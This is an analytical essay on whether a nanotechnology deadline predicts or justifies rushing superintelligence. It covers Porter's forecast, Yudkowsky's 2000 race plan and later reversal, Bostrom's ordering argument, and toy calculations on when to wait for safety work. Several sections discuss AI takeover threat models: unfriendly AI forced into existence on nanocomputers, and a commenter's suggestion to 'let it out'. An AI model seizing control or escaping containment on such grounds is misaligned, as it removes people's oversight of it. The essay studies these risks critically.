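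When Freitas asked for a moratorium on foraging replicators in 2000, no laboratory was close to making one and few people outside the field had any reason to listen. The warning about mirror life was more likely to be heeded because it came from the researchers whose cooperation a ban would need. Porter's narrower definition leaves out risks like mirror life. A laboratory could create a replicator that threatens the biosphere without making any progress in diamondoid mechanosynthesis, and someone following only the microscope work in Ottawa would get no warning of it.

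## How a nanotechnology deadline is used to predict superintelligence soon

In *How to get that Friendly Singularity*, Porter uses the nanotechnology date to shorten his forecast for superhuman intelligence from by the end of the century to within twenty years, unless a technological disaster comes first. He does not explain how the date supports the shorter forecast, so readers have to supply most of the argument.

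Even if the "endgame" begins by 2029, we could not infer from that when superintelligence would arrive, because Porter did not say how long the endgame would last. The argument still needs a reason to expect superintelligence soon after nanotechnology. The reason might be that only a superintelligence could keep nanotechnological weapons under control, that molecular machinery would make AI easy to build, or that a civilisation capable of building either technology is nearly capable of building the other.

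### Weapons that only a superintelligence could police

The argument from control has three premises:

1. People will be able to make planet-killing nanotechnology by 2029.
2. After that, civilisation will not last long unless something prevents anyone from using it.
3. Only a superintelligence could prevent that.

It follows that soon after 2029 there will be either a superintelligence in charge or no civilisation. Porter supplied only the date. The other two premises are a reconstruction, though Yudkowsky, whose thinking Porter was trying to capture, had written similar things. In January 2000, he told den Otter that sooner or later people would "either toast the planet, or come up against something smarter than we are", and that if nobody created superhuman minds, a nanowar would wipe everyone out. *The Plan to Singularity* defines the Singularity he was working towards as the existence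 of at least one mind above the human level with enough power to prevent catastrophe.

Some of Porter's readers argued about whether anything less than a world-ruling superintelligence would be enough. One asked how anybody could be sure that the only alternative was an unfriendly superintelligence, and suggested using teams of people and deliberately limited software. Another answered that he wanted to stop anyone, anywhere, from ever doing certain things. To be equally certain of that by other means, he would have to predict what the rest of the universe would do and intervene in time. Treaties and inspectors can't offer that certainty. But no civilisation has ever had it, and the third premise is much less plausible if people can live with less.

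### Eighty-one years of nuclear weapons

The United States built and used the first nuclear weapons in 1945. In the 81 years since, nuclear war has not ended civilisation, even though no superintelligence has controlled the arsenals.

People made similar either-or predictions about nuclear weapons. In 1960 the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow told American scientists that governments would either accept limits on nuclear arms, starting with a test ban, or see some of the bombs go off within ten years at most. He said that without such limits, the explosions were certain. In 1963 the main nuclear powers made a weak agreement that banned most kinds of test, but the arms race continued for decades and China joined it in 1964. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

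A little arithmetic shows how much this record can tell us. If a weapon has the same chance *p* of ending civilisation every year, the chance of surviving *n* years is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the risk of civilisation ending had been 10 per cent a year, civilisation would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of lasting from 1945 to 2026. At 1 per cent a year, it would have had a 44 per cent chance. Its survival is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year, but only weak evidence against a risk of 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, the chance of survival would take 69 years to fall to one half, so catastrophe would be likely eventually but not soon. A 90 per cent chance that nanotechnology will end civilisation within ten years of its invention is equivalent to a constant risk of about 21 per cent a year.

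The nuclear record also makes the risk look lower than it was, because only survivors can examine it. Close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis suggest that luck helped prevent a nuclear war. A full nuclear war might not have ended civilisation, so these 81 years are weaker evidence about a weapon that certainly would.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that anyone who keeps dealing cards will eventually deal the ace of clubs. He was describing AI projects in a world where a single bad one could cause a global catastrophe, but the analogy applies equally well to replicators. It only supports the claim that a catastrophe will happen eventually, because predicting a date also requires knowing how often people take the risk.

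### Control without a superintelligence

Governments have controlled nuclear weapons, imperfectly, through deterrence, treaties, inspections and limits on the supply of uranium and plutonium. Proliferation was fairly slow. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States, and the fifth country did not test one until 1964. If the first nanofactory took about as much effort as the first nuclear weapons, a few governments would probably have some years to agree on rules and build the satellite monitoring that Freitas proposed before others caught up.

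Yudkowsky himself described a world in which people manage this. In his 2008 chapter, a well-meaning international consortium develops molecular nanotechnology, prevents accidental releases of replicators and, with much greater difficulty, sets up global defences against malicious ones. It keeps the most general machines to itself and gives everyone else configurable building blocks. He did not say that this was likely, but if it is possible, the third premise is false, because people could control the weapons without a superintelligence.

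He was pessimistic about such defences because weapons usually come before the protection against them. Guns preceded bulletproof vests by centuries, people used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine, and nothing can shield a city from a nuclear explosion. Defence did lag in these cases, but civilisation survived all three, in the nuclear case because governments feared retaliation. The main difficulty is that fear of retaliation does not deter an attacker who can stay hidden or wants to die.

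### Why replicators might be worse than warheads

The obvious reply to the nuclear comparison is that replicators spread more easily than nuclear weapons. Inspectors can track the scarce material in a warhead, but one stolen replicator might give the thief everything the original builders had.

This could change the risk a great deal. Suppose that each government or group with such a weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it in any year, independently of the others. With ten of them, the chance that somebody uses it is about 1 per cent a year. With a thousand, it is

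1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63 per cent a year, and civilisation would be very unlikely to last a decade.

However, this calculation applies to a world where many people already have the replicator. Building the first one would take long, deliberate work, as Freitas argued in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, and copying becomes easy only after somebody has succeeded. The makers of nanofactories could also leave out or lock the ability to build more factories. Somebody might break the lock, but that would take more time.

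Disease germs are a closer comparison than warheads because they copy themselves. Several governments developed them as weapons in the twentieth century. An international ban has been in force since 1975, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a large scale. Nobody has caused a civilisation-ending epidemic with a germ weapon. This is some evidence that people who have a self-spreading weapon seldom release it, perhaps because it could come back to kill them. But none of these germs could have killed everyone, so their history is not evidence that the world would survive the release of a weapon that could.

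The reply therefore makes the second premise believable for a late stage, when replicators exist and many people can get them. That stage could begin decades after the first nanofactory. Porter's date is for when anyone could first make such a weapon, and the argument from control includes no estimate of how long after that the late stage would begin.

### Computers powerful enough to find a mind by search

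The argument from computing power leaves war aside:

1. Molecular nanotechnology arrives by 2029.
2. Extremely powerful computers are among its first products.
3. With enough computing power, someone can find a working AI by brute search, without understanding much about intelligence.
4. Someone soon does so.
5. The AI improves itself until it is superintelligent.

Porter again supplied only the date, and his post does not mention computers of this kind. Most of the rest of the argument is in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. He thought that nanocomputers would be among the first, easiest and safest-seeming uses of molecular nanotechnology. So in his story, the careful consortium holds off the replicators, but nanocomputers become widely available and somebody uses them to force an unfriendly AI into existence. The argument's last step is the self-improvement expected of a seed AI. In *Reducing Long-Term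 Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace this idea to I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1965.

Unlike the argument from control, this argument predicts superintelligence. Yudkowsky believed the search could work because natural selection had produced human intelligence without any understanding, by using a ridiculous amount of computation. He thought researchers would need less understanding as hardware improved. But he called the assumption that AI had to wait for large computers extremely questionable.

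Yudkowsky wrote that a desktop nanocomputer could probably exceed the combined brainpower of the entire human population. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is a rough guess, the 6.5 billion people alive in 2006 together performed 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations a second. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that evolution used about 10⁴¹ operations to produce human brains. At that rate, one desktop nanocomputer would need about 490 million years to repeat evolution's computation, and a billion of them would need about six months.

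A billion desktops would need a lot of power, even if building them might be manageable for a technology that copies its own factories. Yudkowsky gives the theoretical minimum for irreversible computing at room temperature as about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. If each operation erases one bit, one desktop dissipates 20 kilowatts and a billion dissipate 2 × 10¹³ watts, about as much power as humanity now uses in total. Real operations would probably erase many more bits. Reversible computing could in principle go below the limit, and a clever search would need far fewer steps than evolution did. Even so, blind search on this scale would be a huge industrial project that a hobbyist could not run on a desk.

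### What happened on ordinary chips

AI researchers have made progress without waiting for nanotechnology. OpenAI reported using about 3 × 10²³ operations to train its language model GPT-3, released in 2020. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. This increase of roughly 1,600 times in five years came from better chips, longer training and heavy spending on very large numbers of chips. Over that period, the systems went from producing plausible paragraphs to writing working software and solving difficult mathematical problems.

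All these chips came from the conventional semiconductor industry, which prints its circuits with light. None of them needed mechanosynthesis.

The record supports part of the argument from computing power. Modern AI training is a kind of automated search. A program adjusts billions of numbers in small steps, each chosen to reduce the system's errors, and the developers often cannot explain how the finished system works. This is far more efficient than evolution's blind trial and error, but it still uses computation in place of understanding, as Yudkowsky feared someone would. Yudkowsky and colleagues had described AI as primarily a software problem, which now seems to understate the importance of hardware. In his January 2000 message, Yudkowsky also thought AI could run on Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM had just announced with a planned speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training GPT-4 at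 that speed would take more than 600 years.

He was right that AI did not need molecular nanotechnology. He argued this against den Otter, who wanted to become superhuman himself. He said that copying a human mind into a computer would require advanced nanotechnology and so would come after the nanotechnological weapons. In 2008 he still thought that brain scanning would most probably depend on nanotechnology. He argued that by the time people could scan a brain, they would have more than enough computing power to build an AI instead.

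Molecular nanotechnology could still speed up AI if it arrived first. But predicting when it will arrive gives us at most a date by which computers would become very cheap, and AI developers have found another way to get enormous amounts of computation.

### Nanotechnology as a sign of progress

A looser argument connecting the two dates starts from Porter's belief that only a disruption on the scale of a civilisation-ending disaster would halt progress towards superhuman intelligence. It adds the premise that technologies advance roughly together, so that nanotechnology indicates how far science in general has come. A civilisation that can build free-living diamondoid replicators would then be able to build a superintelligence at about the same time, even if neither technology helps with the other.

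Porter did not state the added premise, and it has little historical support. People landed on the Moon in 1969 with a guidance computer that had about four kilobytes of erasable memory. A forecaster who used either rockets or computers as a sign of general progress would have been badly wrong about the other.

The AI progress of the past fifteen years shows that the state of nanotechnology is useless for predicting when superintelligence will arrive. Anyone who judged the state of AI by the state of mechanosynthesis would conclude that superintelligence was very far off, and would have missed nearly everything AI companies have done since 2009. The premise that nanotechnology never arrives long before superintelligence might still be true.

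A nanotechnology forecast could still help predict superintelligence if the two share a cause. Faster computers help chemists simulate reactions and also help train AI, so very fast computers make both technologies more likely. In that case, it makes more sense to track computer speed directly.

### A deadline for either of two outcomes

Suppose that the argument from control is sound after all. Let *S* mean that superintelligence arrives by some date, and *C* that a catastrophe ends civilisation by then. The argument shows that

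P(*S* or *C*) ≈ 1.

The argument is compatible with a 99 per cent chance of superintelligence and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, or with the reverse. Forecasting superintelligence requires a separate estimate of how quickly people can build it. Someone who accepts the argument but thinks superintelligence is fifty years away should expect a catastrophe. The weapons would make superintelligence more desirable, which might attract money and effort, but they would not solve any of the technical problems.

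In a March 1999 message, Yudkowsky put nanowar before 2015, but his most realistic estimate for a self-improving AI reaching superintelligence was 2020. He argued that people should try to build the AI faster, and did not move his estimate earlier to meet the nanowar deadline.

The two outcomes can also overlap, since an unfriendly superintelligence might end civilisation. It is also possible that neither happens. *The Plan to Singularity* defined failure as an event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System, and treated a war with billions of deaths as probably "at least a partial failure". The survivors of such a war might need decades to rebuild, with superintelligence still far off. Porter's escape clause covers this case if the war ends civilisation, but not if civilisation survives, poorer and more frightened.

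It may be hard to tell whether superintelligence has arrived. Porter said that his prediction assumes intelligence is a single, objective quality by which minds can be ranked, and that a fully objective definition would take a lot of conceptual work. One of his readers pointed out that groups of people working with software were already superhuman in some ways, such as breadth of knowledge. An AI might be far better than people at mathematics and still worse at running a laboratory. Anyone who checks Porter's prediction in 2029 will need to decide whether being superhuman in only some ways counts as superintelligence.

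People who now expect superintelligence within a few years reason mainly from the measured abilities of AI systems, the growth of computing power and the use of AI in AI research, not from a nanotechnology deadline. Most of them would have little reason to change their dates if mechanosynthesis were proved impossible.

Porter returned to the subject in the early 2020s but did not repeat his twenty-year limit or offer a new one. He still thought grey goo should be physically possible, and said the only reason not to worry much about it was the lack of research funding. He also observed that Yudkowsky now held a place in the culture like the one Drexler once had, with AI as the crucial technology. AI has not been held back by a lack of funding, which Porter blamed for the delay in nanotechnology.

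## The argument for building superintelligence before nanotechnology

A nanotechnology deadline can be a reason to hurry to build superintelligence, even though it is a poor guide to when superintelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky used it that way in *The Plan to Singularity*. "To win, we need to create an AI," he wrote. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." He thought AI was the most promising way to create a superhuman mind, and that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race.

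In *SITE*, the message announcing the plan on New Year's Day, Yudkowsky (2000) gave 2010 as the target, assuming that work started soon. In the plan itself, he preferred 2005. He wanted a seed AI running before nanotechnological weapons could kill everyone, and ideally before they had killed a large part of humanity.

### How to win the race

Yudkowsky expected that, without any special effort, nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 and AI around 2020. The nanotechnology date turned out to be far too early. For AI to come first, it had to arrive in five to ten years instead of twenty, so progress had to be two to four times faster. He thought money and talent could speed up AI fairly easily. He didn't expect anyone to be able to copy a human mind into a computer until 2040, and he thought bringing that forward far enough was basically impossible.

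He doubted that a private team could work that fast. He proposed an open-source AI architecture that volunteers around the world would improve, as they had improved the Linux operating system. Its first commercial use would be helping programmers write and debug software. If this cut costs, companies would adopt the architecture, an industry would grow around it, and a non-profit Singularity Institute would fund the final seed AI. He estimated that about $100,000 would start the work, and that the project would need access to $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years.

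After the Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note calling much of this obsolete, because a private research team now seemed able to do the job with fewer resources. A commenter on the LessWrong post *why safety is not safe* later questioned this, on the grounds that Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, wrote only about two per cent of its kernel himself, and a mind ought to be harder to build than an operating system.

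The urgency came from Yudkowsky's prediction that powerful organisations would develop nanotechnology's military uses at top speed, try to keep it from everyone else, and use it at once for blackmail or attack. He also expected individuals to try to hack into the systems or seize power. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that make war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons lack those limits.

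Yet he admitted he found the descent into chaos hard to picture. He could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each stage, or how long the software would take. This is a large gap in an argument about a race, because governments will have years of warning if the early machines are weak but none if the first ones are already decisive.

### If nanotechnology came first

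If nanotechnology arrived before superintelligence, Yudkowsky's first priority was to keep some people alive, probably in "survival stations" in space. A station would have to support life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a full society, be ready before military nanotechnology, and stay out of the line of fire. Since nobody could build one in 2000, he suggested designing stations in advance, so that people could launch them soon after nanotechnology made them possible. He thought even a funded paper on the requirements for a station would be an improvement.

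The fallback he considered most effective was a brute-force seed AI. Programmers would design it in advance but not run it until nanotechnology provided enormously fast computers. The program would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching far more possibilities. His model was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By his recollection, it examined two billion moves a second while Kasparov examined two. If the same approach worked for general intelligence, the dangerous period would last only from the first nanotechnology to the first nanocomputers, or slightly longer.

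If that failed, doctors might attach tiny devices to brain cells in the hope of making somebody clever enough to write the AI or otherwise save humanity. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nanotechnological weapons would probably come first, because devices that work safely inside a brain are much more advanced than weapons that work in the open air. He thought a nuclear war would set civilisation back by ten to fifty years, and proposed storing AI research somewhere likely to survive one, perhaps in Australia, so that the survivors would have a better chance of reaching AI before nanotechnology the second time.

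The brute-force AI shows how little he worried about AI itself in 2000. It would have been a poorly understood program that rewrote itself on the most powerful computers ever built, during a world crisis. His 2008 chapter on AI and global risk presents as the disaster a scenario in which somebody uses nanocomputers to force an AI into existence in much the same way.

### Thirty per cent against twenty

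In an appendix, Yudkowsky explained how to choose between actions that make different futures more or less likely. For each action, one multiplies the probability of each future by its value and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. He gave an example with two actions but didn't finish the calculation. Action A1 has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanowar and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity. For A2, the chances are 20 and 45 per cent.

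Let nanowar have a value of 0, the Singularity a value of 1, and everything else a value of *v*. "Everything else" has a probability of 20 per cent under A1 and 35 per cent under A2, so the totals are

A1: 0.50 + 0.20*v*

A2: 0.45 + 0.35*v*.

If the other futures are worth nothing, A1 has the higher total, 0.50 to 0.45. The totals are equal when 0.15*v* = 0.05, so A2 has the higher total if *v* is more than one third.

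The answer depends on how much it is worth to survive for now without a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's view suggests that it is worth a lot, since he wrote that if intelligence survives in the Solar System, there will be a Singularity sooner or later. Suppose the survivors face the same odds repeatedly until they either reach a Singularity or die out. The eventual chance of a Singularity is then 50/80, or 62.5 per cent, under A1 and 45/65, or about 69 per cent, under A2, even though A2 makes a Singularity less likely in the short run.

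He could have replied that the odds would get worse with time, as more people gained access to nanotechnology. But they would have to get much worse for *v* to fall below a third.

The value of 1 for the Singularity is also generous. In October 1999, mailing list member Xiaoguang Li suggested that humanity was more than 99 per cent likely to be insignificant to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know, but would put humanity's chance of surviving a Singularity between 10 and 60 per cent. If that chance is *s*, A2 wins whenever *v* is more than *s*/3, a threshold between about 3 and 20 per cent. The more dangerous superintelligence is, the stronger the case for reducing the risk of war and accepting a slower path.

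However, he cared about more than human survival. In July 1999, den Otter quoted him as saying that his first allegiance was not to humanity. Someone who values a superintelligence even if it replaces people has less reason to care about *s* and more reason to hurry.

He also wrote that he had never used this arithmetic for a real decision, because rough relative sizes were enough to give clear advice. He thought that if small changes in the assumptions changed the advice, one should use another method. In his example, the result depends on a difference of five percentage points if *v* is zero, and a modest value for *v* reverses it.

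### Den Otter's objections

Den Otter thought creating a superintelligence and hoping for its goodwill was "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He wanted a group of people to upload simultaneously, and to use AI only after everything else had failed. In his view, causing a Singularity to prevent a nanowar was like using a nuclear weapon against a riot.

His best argument used Yudkowsky's own dates, which were then 2015 for nanotechnology and 2020 for AI. If nanotechnology was as dangerous as Yudkowsky said, five years was "ample time to wipe out civilization" before AI arrived. Yudkowsky could answer that the dates assumed nobody intervened, and that he meant to intervene. But by 2000 the gap between his dates had grown to ten years, so AI would have to be sped up even more. His argument also has a problem if civilisation could survive five or ten years of nanotechnology, because the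 danger would then not be immediate enough to force people to accept whatever superintelligence they could get.

Den Otter also objected that nanotechnology left "some room for error", while AI left little or none. People could hide from nanotechnology, fight it, or use it to move into space and live there until they could become superhuman themselves. They could do none of this against a superintelligence that wanted to stop them. Yudkowsky's survival stations rest on much the same assumption, that people in space could outlast a nanowar on Earth.

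Yudkowsky had already addressed part of this in his reply to den Otter in March of that year. He thought there was almost no chance of a future with neither nanotechnology nor superintelligence. He preferred the risk of superintelligence to that of "ravenous goo" because a superintelligence might be kind, while the goo certainly would not be. He added that, whatever people wanted, building an AI "as fast as possible" gave them the best chance of getting it, almost regardless of how likely the AI was to be hostile.

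That reply compares the worst form of nanotechnology with superintelligence in general. Goo cannot be kind, but as den Otter said, people might defeat it or escape from it, and it might never exist. The relevant comparison is between humanity's chance of surviving a world with nanotechnology and its chance of surviving a hastily built superintelligence. Yudkowsky does not estimate either chance in his argument.

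Commenters on *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) had a similar argument that year. Lara Foster thought the first serious accident with nanotechnology would probably poison a water supply and kill several thousand people, and that governments would then regulate the technology heavily. Zubon replied that an assembler that copied itself every six minutes would multiply a thousandfold every hour, which would leave no time for regulation. Zubon thought only a self-improving AI could react fast enough, and guessed that it would then be time to "let it out."

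Zubon's calculation assumes a free-living replicator. Cruder machines would come first, and an accident with one of them could serve as the warning Foster expected. Her scenario is a weaker answer to the fear of nanowar, because a government with a lead in nanotechnology might respond to a small disaster by building more weapons.

### Yudkowsky gives up the race

In 1999, Yudkowsky had two reasons for wanting to build superintelligence quickly. He thought nobody could stop nanotechnology or AI, because profit, idealism and general technical progress were driving both, and both would become easier until one person could build them. "We can't slow down," Yudkowsky told Li. "We can't pick and choose." He also thought careful work would make little difference to how a superintelligence behaved. If benevolent superintelligences were possible, it would be because nothing prevented them, not because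 people had made "a heroic effort". On that view, spending more years on preparation would increase the danger from nanotechnology without making AI safer.

Yudkowsky later traced the first belief to his childhood. At nine, he read a book by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle that attacked predictions of famine and resource shortages. He came to see history as a long struggle between scientists and the people who had opposed vaccination and steam engines. When he first thought about dangerous technologies, he was already "allergized" to anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits. He still defended part of this attitude in 2008, citing an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying useful drugs.

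A reader named Emiya objected that lessons from medicine don't carry over to all technology. An unsafe steam engine in the 1800s might have killed dozens of people, and the historical record cannot show what happens when one mistake can kill everyone. This is a good objection to using the record to argue for haste, and Yudkowsky's fear of nanotechnology depended on the same point.

By 2001 Yudkowsky had begun to treat the behaviour of an AI as a design problem, but he still did not support stopping AI development. In the contents of *Creating Friendly AI*, he marked relinquishment (giving up a technology) with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus.

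The larger change came in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he realised he had spent six years avoiding a change of plan, and that he now had to stop and say "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet." He understood that "Nature was still allowed to say 'So what?' and kill you" even if he could construct an argument that some action was the best available.

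This undercuts the plan of 2000, because a fast AI project can be better than a nanowar and still be unsafe. If an unprepared attempt is dangerous enough, even the best of the plans considered may kill everyone, and the right response is to look for others.

A reader asked whether Yudkowsky had gone back to considering other routes, and quoted a passage he wrote in December 2002. In it, Yudkowsky said he would like to see research on improving human intelligence and would offer his ideas to anyone who could spend at least $100 million a year on it. That route had seemed too slow in the 2000 plan. He was now open to it again, but he thought it was getting too little attention to be funded, and computers kept getting faster in the meantime.

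In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that people would not see what the problem required of them until they could turn their backs on their rivals and "the ticking clock". He had noticed other researchers ignoring basic problems that looked to him like "automatic killers", while warning him that somebody else would take the prize if he delayed.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, was one of those who gave him that warning. Legg expected that making an AI friendly would take longer than making the first powerful one, so a team that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose to a less careful team, and its work would not affect the future. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. The researcher Carl Shulman accepted that dropping some precautions can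 be right if it stops a more reckless rival from winning, but warned that people use this argument in a biased way.

Legg's objection repeats the earlier deadline argument, except that a rival laboratory sets the deadline instead of nanotechnology. Nesov's reply is correct if an unfriendly AI would be equally deadly no matter who built it. If caution reduces the danger only incrementally, a careful team that finishes second achieves little unless the winner uses its results.

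In 1999, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence quickly because it might prevent a war. By 2023, he was calling for an end to all large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should fear a war less than a violation of the ban.

### Which technology should come first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more careful version of the argument in 2002, without setting a target date. He acknowledged that superintelligence is dangerous too, but thought people would have to face its dangers eventually in any case. He argued that getting superintelligence early would reduce other dangers, while getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology so much that defences would soon follow the first dangerous replicators.

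Bostrom repeated the point in chapter 14 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Let *a* be the chance that the arrival of superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does, if no superintelligence exists to control it. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it removes the danger from nanotechnology, so humanity's chance of survival is

1 − *a*.

If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both:

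(1 − *n*)(1 − *a*).

The second number is smaller whenever *n* is above zero and *a* is below one. With *a* at 30 per cent and *n* at 10 per cent, the chance of survival is 70 per cent if superintelligence comes first and 63 per cent if nanotechnology does. The conclusion holds even if superintelligence is much more dangerous than nanotechnology. This makes the argument stronger than Yudkowsky's, which depended on nanotechnology being close and nearly always fatal.

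But the calculation uses the same *a* on both lines, and a delay may give people more time to learn how to build superintelligence safely. In this example, it is better to build nanotechnology first if the delay reduces *a* to below about 22 per cent. Bostrom acknowledged that the case for building superintelligence sooner assumes that its risk does not fall with time, and that delay might be better if the risk does fall.

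The delay could also make matters worse. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, summarises Bostrom's reasons for thinking faster computers are probably bad. They make it easier to build an AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works, and they help small projects that may be less careful. Nanotechnology might greatly increase computing power, so its early arrival could raise *a* and strengthen the case for building superintelligence first.

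Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk to explain when speed helps. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition, such as living with nuclear weapons, and adds up for as long as the condition lasts. A *step risk* comes from making a transition and ends when the transition is over. Bostrom's example was crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Superintelligence is mainly a step risk if it arrives quickly, while a world with nanotechnological weapons and nothing to control them would be a state risk. Hurrying reduces exposure to state risks but does not in itself make a step safer.

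He judged the present state risk to be low. He thought an extinction-scale catastrophe was very unlikely if technology stayed at its current level for a decade, and that an extra decade of preparation might make later steps considerably safer.

*Superintelligence 27* includes Kenzi Amodei's objection to this. There are about 10²² visible stars, and nobody has seen a civilisation spreading from any of them, so something must stop nearly all potential civilisations. Amodei argued that it probably isn't hostile AI, because an AI that took over its planet and colonised space would be as visible as the people it replaced. If the obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, it probably comes before superintelligence, and the present state risk is higher than Bostrom thought.

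One reader replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation without ever leaving its planet. Another thought the known dangers, even in combination, were not deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation, which makes it more likely that the obstacle is one humanity has already passed, such as the origin of life. The objection also doesn't specify when a catastrophe would happen. A 90 per cent chance of catastrophe spread evenly over the next thousand years is about 0.23 per cent a year, but the same chance spread over fifty years is about 4.5 per cent a year. Those two rates can lead to opposite decisions about whether to wait.

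Bostrom recommended *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the weapons. Freitas's moratorium and satellite monitoring fit this approach. It works only if people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Yudkowsky assumed that they could, but only by speeding up AI, because he thought nobody could hold nanotechnology back for long.

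Ray Kurzweil argued in 2006 that friendly AI could defend against self-replicating nanobots. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", proposed an "AI nanny" only somewhat smarter than people. It would guide humanity through the development of dangerous technologies and delay full superintelligence until people understood it better. If such a limited system is possible, the threat from nanotechnology is a reason to build it first and take longer to develop superintelligence. But the nanny would still have to be powerful enough to police the world, so it would bring some of the same dangers as superintelligence.

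### When a year of preparation is worth the risk

Suppose a team could either build a superintelligence now, with a probability *f* of catastrophe, or spend another year on safety work, which would lower that probability to *f*′. During that year, there is a probability *h* that something else, such as a nanowar, destroys civilisation. Suppose also that a superintelligence that goes well removes all the other dangers.

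If the team builds now, humanity survives with probability 1 − *f*. If it waits, humanity has to survive the year and then the superintelligence, so waiting is better if

(1 − *h*)(1 − *f*′) > 1 − *f*.

Take *f* as 30 per cent and *f*′ as 28 per cent. Building now gives a 70 per cent chance of survival. If *h* is 1 per cent, waiting gives 0.99 × 0.72, or about 71.3 per cent, so the team should wait. If *h* is 5 per cent, waiting gives 68.4 per cent, and the team should build now. Rearranging the condition gives the highest yearly risk at which waiting is still worthwhile:

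*h* < (*f* − *f*′)/(1 − *f*′).

In this example, the limit is about 2.8 per cent a year.

If preparation achieves nothing, *f*′ equals *f* and the limit is zero, so any outside danger is a reason to hurry. This was roughly Yudkowsky's position in 1999, when he thought that effort would not determine whether a superintelligence was benevolent. He later came to believe that preparation mattered, so he could stop favoring haste while still fearing nanotechnology as much as before.

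The limit also depends on how dangerous superintelligence is to begin with. These are the results if a year of work always lowers the risk by two percentage points:

| Risk if built now | Risk after a year | Wait if the yearly outside risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 28% | 2.8% |
| 60% | 58% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 88% | 16.7% |

In the last row, reducing the risk by two points, from 90 to 88 per cent, raises the chance of survival from 10 to 12 per cent, an increase of a fifth. Someone who expects superintelligence to go badly should therefore accept more danger from nanotechnology to gain time, provided the time is useful.

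Safety work will probably produce smaller gains as the easier problems run out. Suppose the risk from superintelligence starts at 30 per cent and falls by one fifteenth of its current value every year, reaching 28 per cent after the first year. If the outside risk stays at 1 per cent a year, the best plan is to wait twelve years. By then the risk from superintelligence is about 13 per cent, and the overall chance of survival, including the outside risk during the wait, is about 77 per cent.

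A nanotechnology deadline matters here if the outside risk jumps when the technology arrives. Suppose the risk rises from 1 to 10 per cent a year after the fifth year. The team should then wait five years and build just before the jump, which gives about a 75 per cent chance of survival. The deadline shortens the wait by seven years but lowers the chance of survival by only about two percentage points, because the first years of preparation achieve the most. It also gives no reason to rush during the first five years.

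The condition leaves out rivals, which were Legg's concern. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a less careful team builds a superintelligence first, with a 60 per cent risk of catastrophe. With the original figures and *h* at 1 per cent, waiting now gives

0.99 × (0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.40) ≈ 0.68,

which is less than the 70 per cent for building at once. A small chance of a reckless rival can thus outweigh a year of useful work. It also makes an agreement with the rival more valuable, since waiting becomes the better choice again if both sides do it.

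The condition concerns only humanity's survival. *Superintelligence 27* also reports Bostrom's point that those who care mainly about people alive today have another reason to favor speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century. The notes add that this reason weakens once there is a reasonable chance of greatly extending life by other means, since people alive today would then lose much more in a catastrophe.

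All these figures are invented, and nobody can measure *f* directly. The team's choice was also hypothetical in 1999, because nobody could have built a superintelligence that year or the next. People could instead choose how much effort to put into making AI powerful and how much into making it safe.

### Saving lives for a thousand dollars each

A satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum applied expected-value reasoning to the race against grey goo. It takes an estimate, from Bostrom, that the future could contain 10⁵² lives. If rushing to build friendly AI has only a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving them, that is equivalent to saving

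10⁵² × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹² lives,

or a trillion. At $3,000 a life, a figure attributed to the charity evaluator GiveWell, donors should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion. And since there is some chance that the number of future lives is infinite, they should really be willing to spend an infinite amount.

The author then jokingly asked for $1 million a year, claiming at least a 1 in 10⁴⁸ chance of building friendly AI in ten to twenty years. The arithmetic is correct. That chance equals 10,000 lives saved in expectation, so the project would cost $1,000 to $2,000 per life, less than the charities.

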